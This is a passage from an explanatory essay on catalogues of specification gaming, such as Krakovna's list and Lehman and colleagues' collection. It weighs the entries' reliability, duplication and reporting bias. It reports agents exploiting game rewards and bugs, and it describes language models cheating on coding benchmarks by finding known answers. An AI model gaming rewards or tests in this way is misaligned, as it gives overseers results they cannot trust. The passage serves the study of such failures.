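One user of Krakovna's list recalled having to make up examples in conversations about AI risk, unsure whether anything like them had happened. With the list, the user could choose a real case and send the other person its source. This is much better than how the tank story spread, with people repeating it for decades without an original report.

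The list's entry on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* includes a possible correction. It first says that the agent exploited a flaw in the emulator to make a key reappear, then adds that this "may be an intentional feature of the game rather than a bug" and links to a discussion. If the key was meant to reappear, the agent used an ordinary rule of the game. Readers can judge for themselves because the entry includes both the claim and the objection, but a later list that copied only the first sentence would leave out the objection.

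Some questionable entries have no such note. One describes computer-controlled ships in the game *Elite Dangerous* that acquired extremely powerful weapons. According to the quotation in the entry, "some form of networking issue" let the game combine the properties of different weapons. The quotation doesn't mention an objective that the ships were gaming, so the case may not belong on the list.

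Comparing collections can also expose a disagreement. In the Atari game *Q\*bert*, an agent repeatedly earned points by luring an enemy off the edge with it. Lehman and colleagues write that the game failed to count the agent's fall as a lost life. According to Krakovna's list, the points were enough to earn an extra life. The accounts therefore differ on whether a bug saved the agent from losing a life or the agent lost one and earned it back under the normal rules. Readers can check both against the 2018 University of Freiburg paper that the two collections cite.

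The credits also show which accounts depend on each other. Of the 62 entries in the 2024 copy, 14 cite or credit Lehman and colleagues. Another 14 credit Branwen, Irpan or Stuart Armstrong, who had all collected examples. Nine link to a section of *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that offers alternatives to the tank story. Someone who finds Sims's falling creatures in both main collections can therefore tell from the credit column that it is one account repeated.

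Some projects also appear in more than one entry. Murphy's game-playing program has three entries, Sims's creatures have three and Eurisko has two. The list covers about 52 separate projects. That is still a large and varied collection, but it has fewer independent examples than rows.

### What a collection can show

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a kind of failure can occur. The boat case shows that an agent can score well in a racing game without finishing the race, even if no other agent ever does so. Retelling a case adds no evidence, so repeating the tank story does not show that the failure it describes can occur.

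Krakovna found that people shown one example tended to suggest an easy way to close that loophole. Fifty examples made it harder to believe that designers could foresee every loophole. This argument depends on how varied the cases are, not on how common they are, so a few duplicates or doubtful entries don't undermine it. Lehman and colleagues add that designers often did fix the problem once they had seen it, sometimes after several attempts. The collections are therefore stronger evidence that loopholes are hard to anticipate than that they are impossible to close.

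Including more than the most famous story of each kind also helps researchers sort failures into types. Krakovna used the list to separate badly defined rewards, as in the boat race, from rewards whose implementation contained a bug, as in one of the *Q\*bert* cases.

Neither collection can show how often specification gaming happens, because researchers submit the runs that surprised them and have no reason to submit those that went as intended. Krakovna thinks the list appeals to people partly because they enjoy reading about AI cheating in unexpected ways. Amusing cases can attract readers who then send in more amusing cases. Kotaku wrote about the list after Jim Crawford, the developer of the game series *Frog Fractions*, and others shared it on Twitter. According to a comment under *Specification gaming examples in AI*, recent attention had brought a number of new submissions.

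A simple formula shows why the length of the list doesn't reveal the failure rate. Let N be the number of projects, f the fraction in which specification gaming occurs and r the fraction of those cases that someone reports to the list. Then

number of entries = N × f × r

The list would have 62 entries if 1,000 projects had a 50% failure rate and 12.4% of the failures were reported, or if 100,000 projects had a 1% failure rate and 6.2% were reported. Growth in the list is just as ambiguous, since it could come from more failures, more projects or more people who know where to send their stories.

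Lehman and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the number and variety of their examples suggest that surprise is common in digital evolution. An open call to a large field would produce plenty of examples even if surprises were rare. Their better argument is that papers usually report the final successful experiment and leave out earlier failures, so the published literature probably understates the problem. They also propose a survey of how often researchers are surprised, which could show how common surprises are, although it would still rely on researchers' own reports.

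Experiments with a fixed number of trials avoid part of this difficulty. Skalse and colleagues cite work by Pan and colleagues, who built imperfect rewards for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. That count includes the settings where they found no reward hacking, so it doesn't depend on which cases make good stories. But the researchers designed the rewards to test for reward hacking, so five in nine is not the rate for ordinary projects.

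Rogero follows the early anecdotes with measurements of current language models. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, had an auditor model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from finding a known answer instead of working one out. Transluce studied records of people using coding agents and judged that nearly 2% of the records contained severe cheating. The two percentages measure different behaviour in different settings, so they can't be averaged into a general rate, but each is based on a defined set of cases that another researcher could check.
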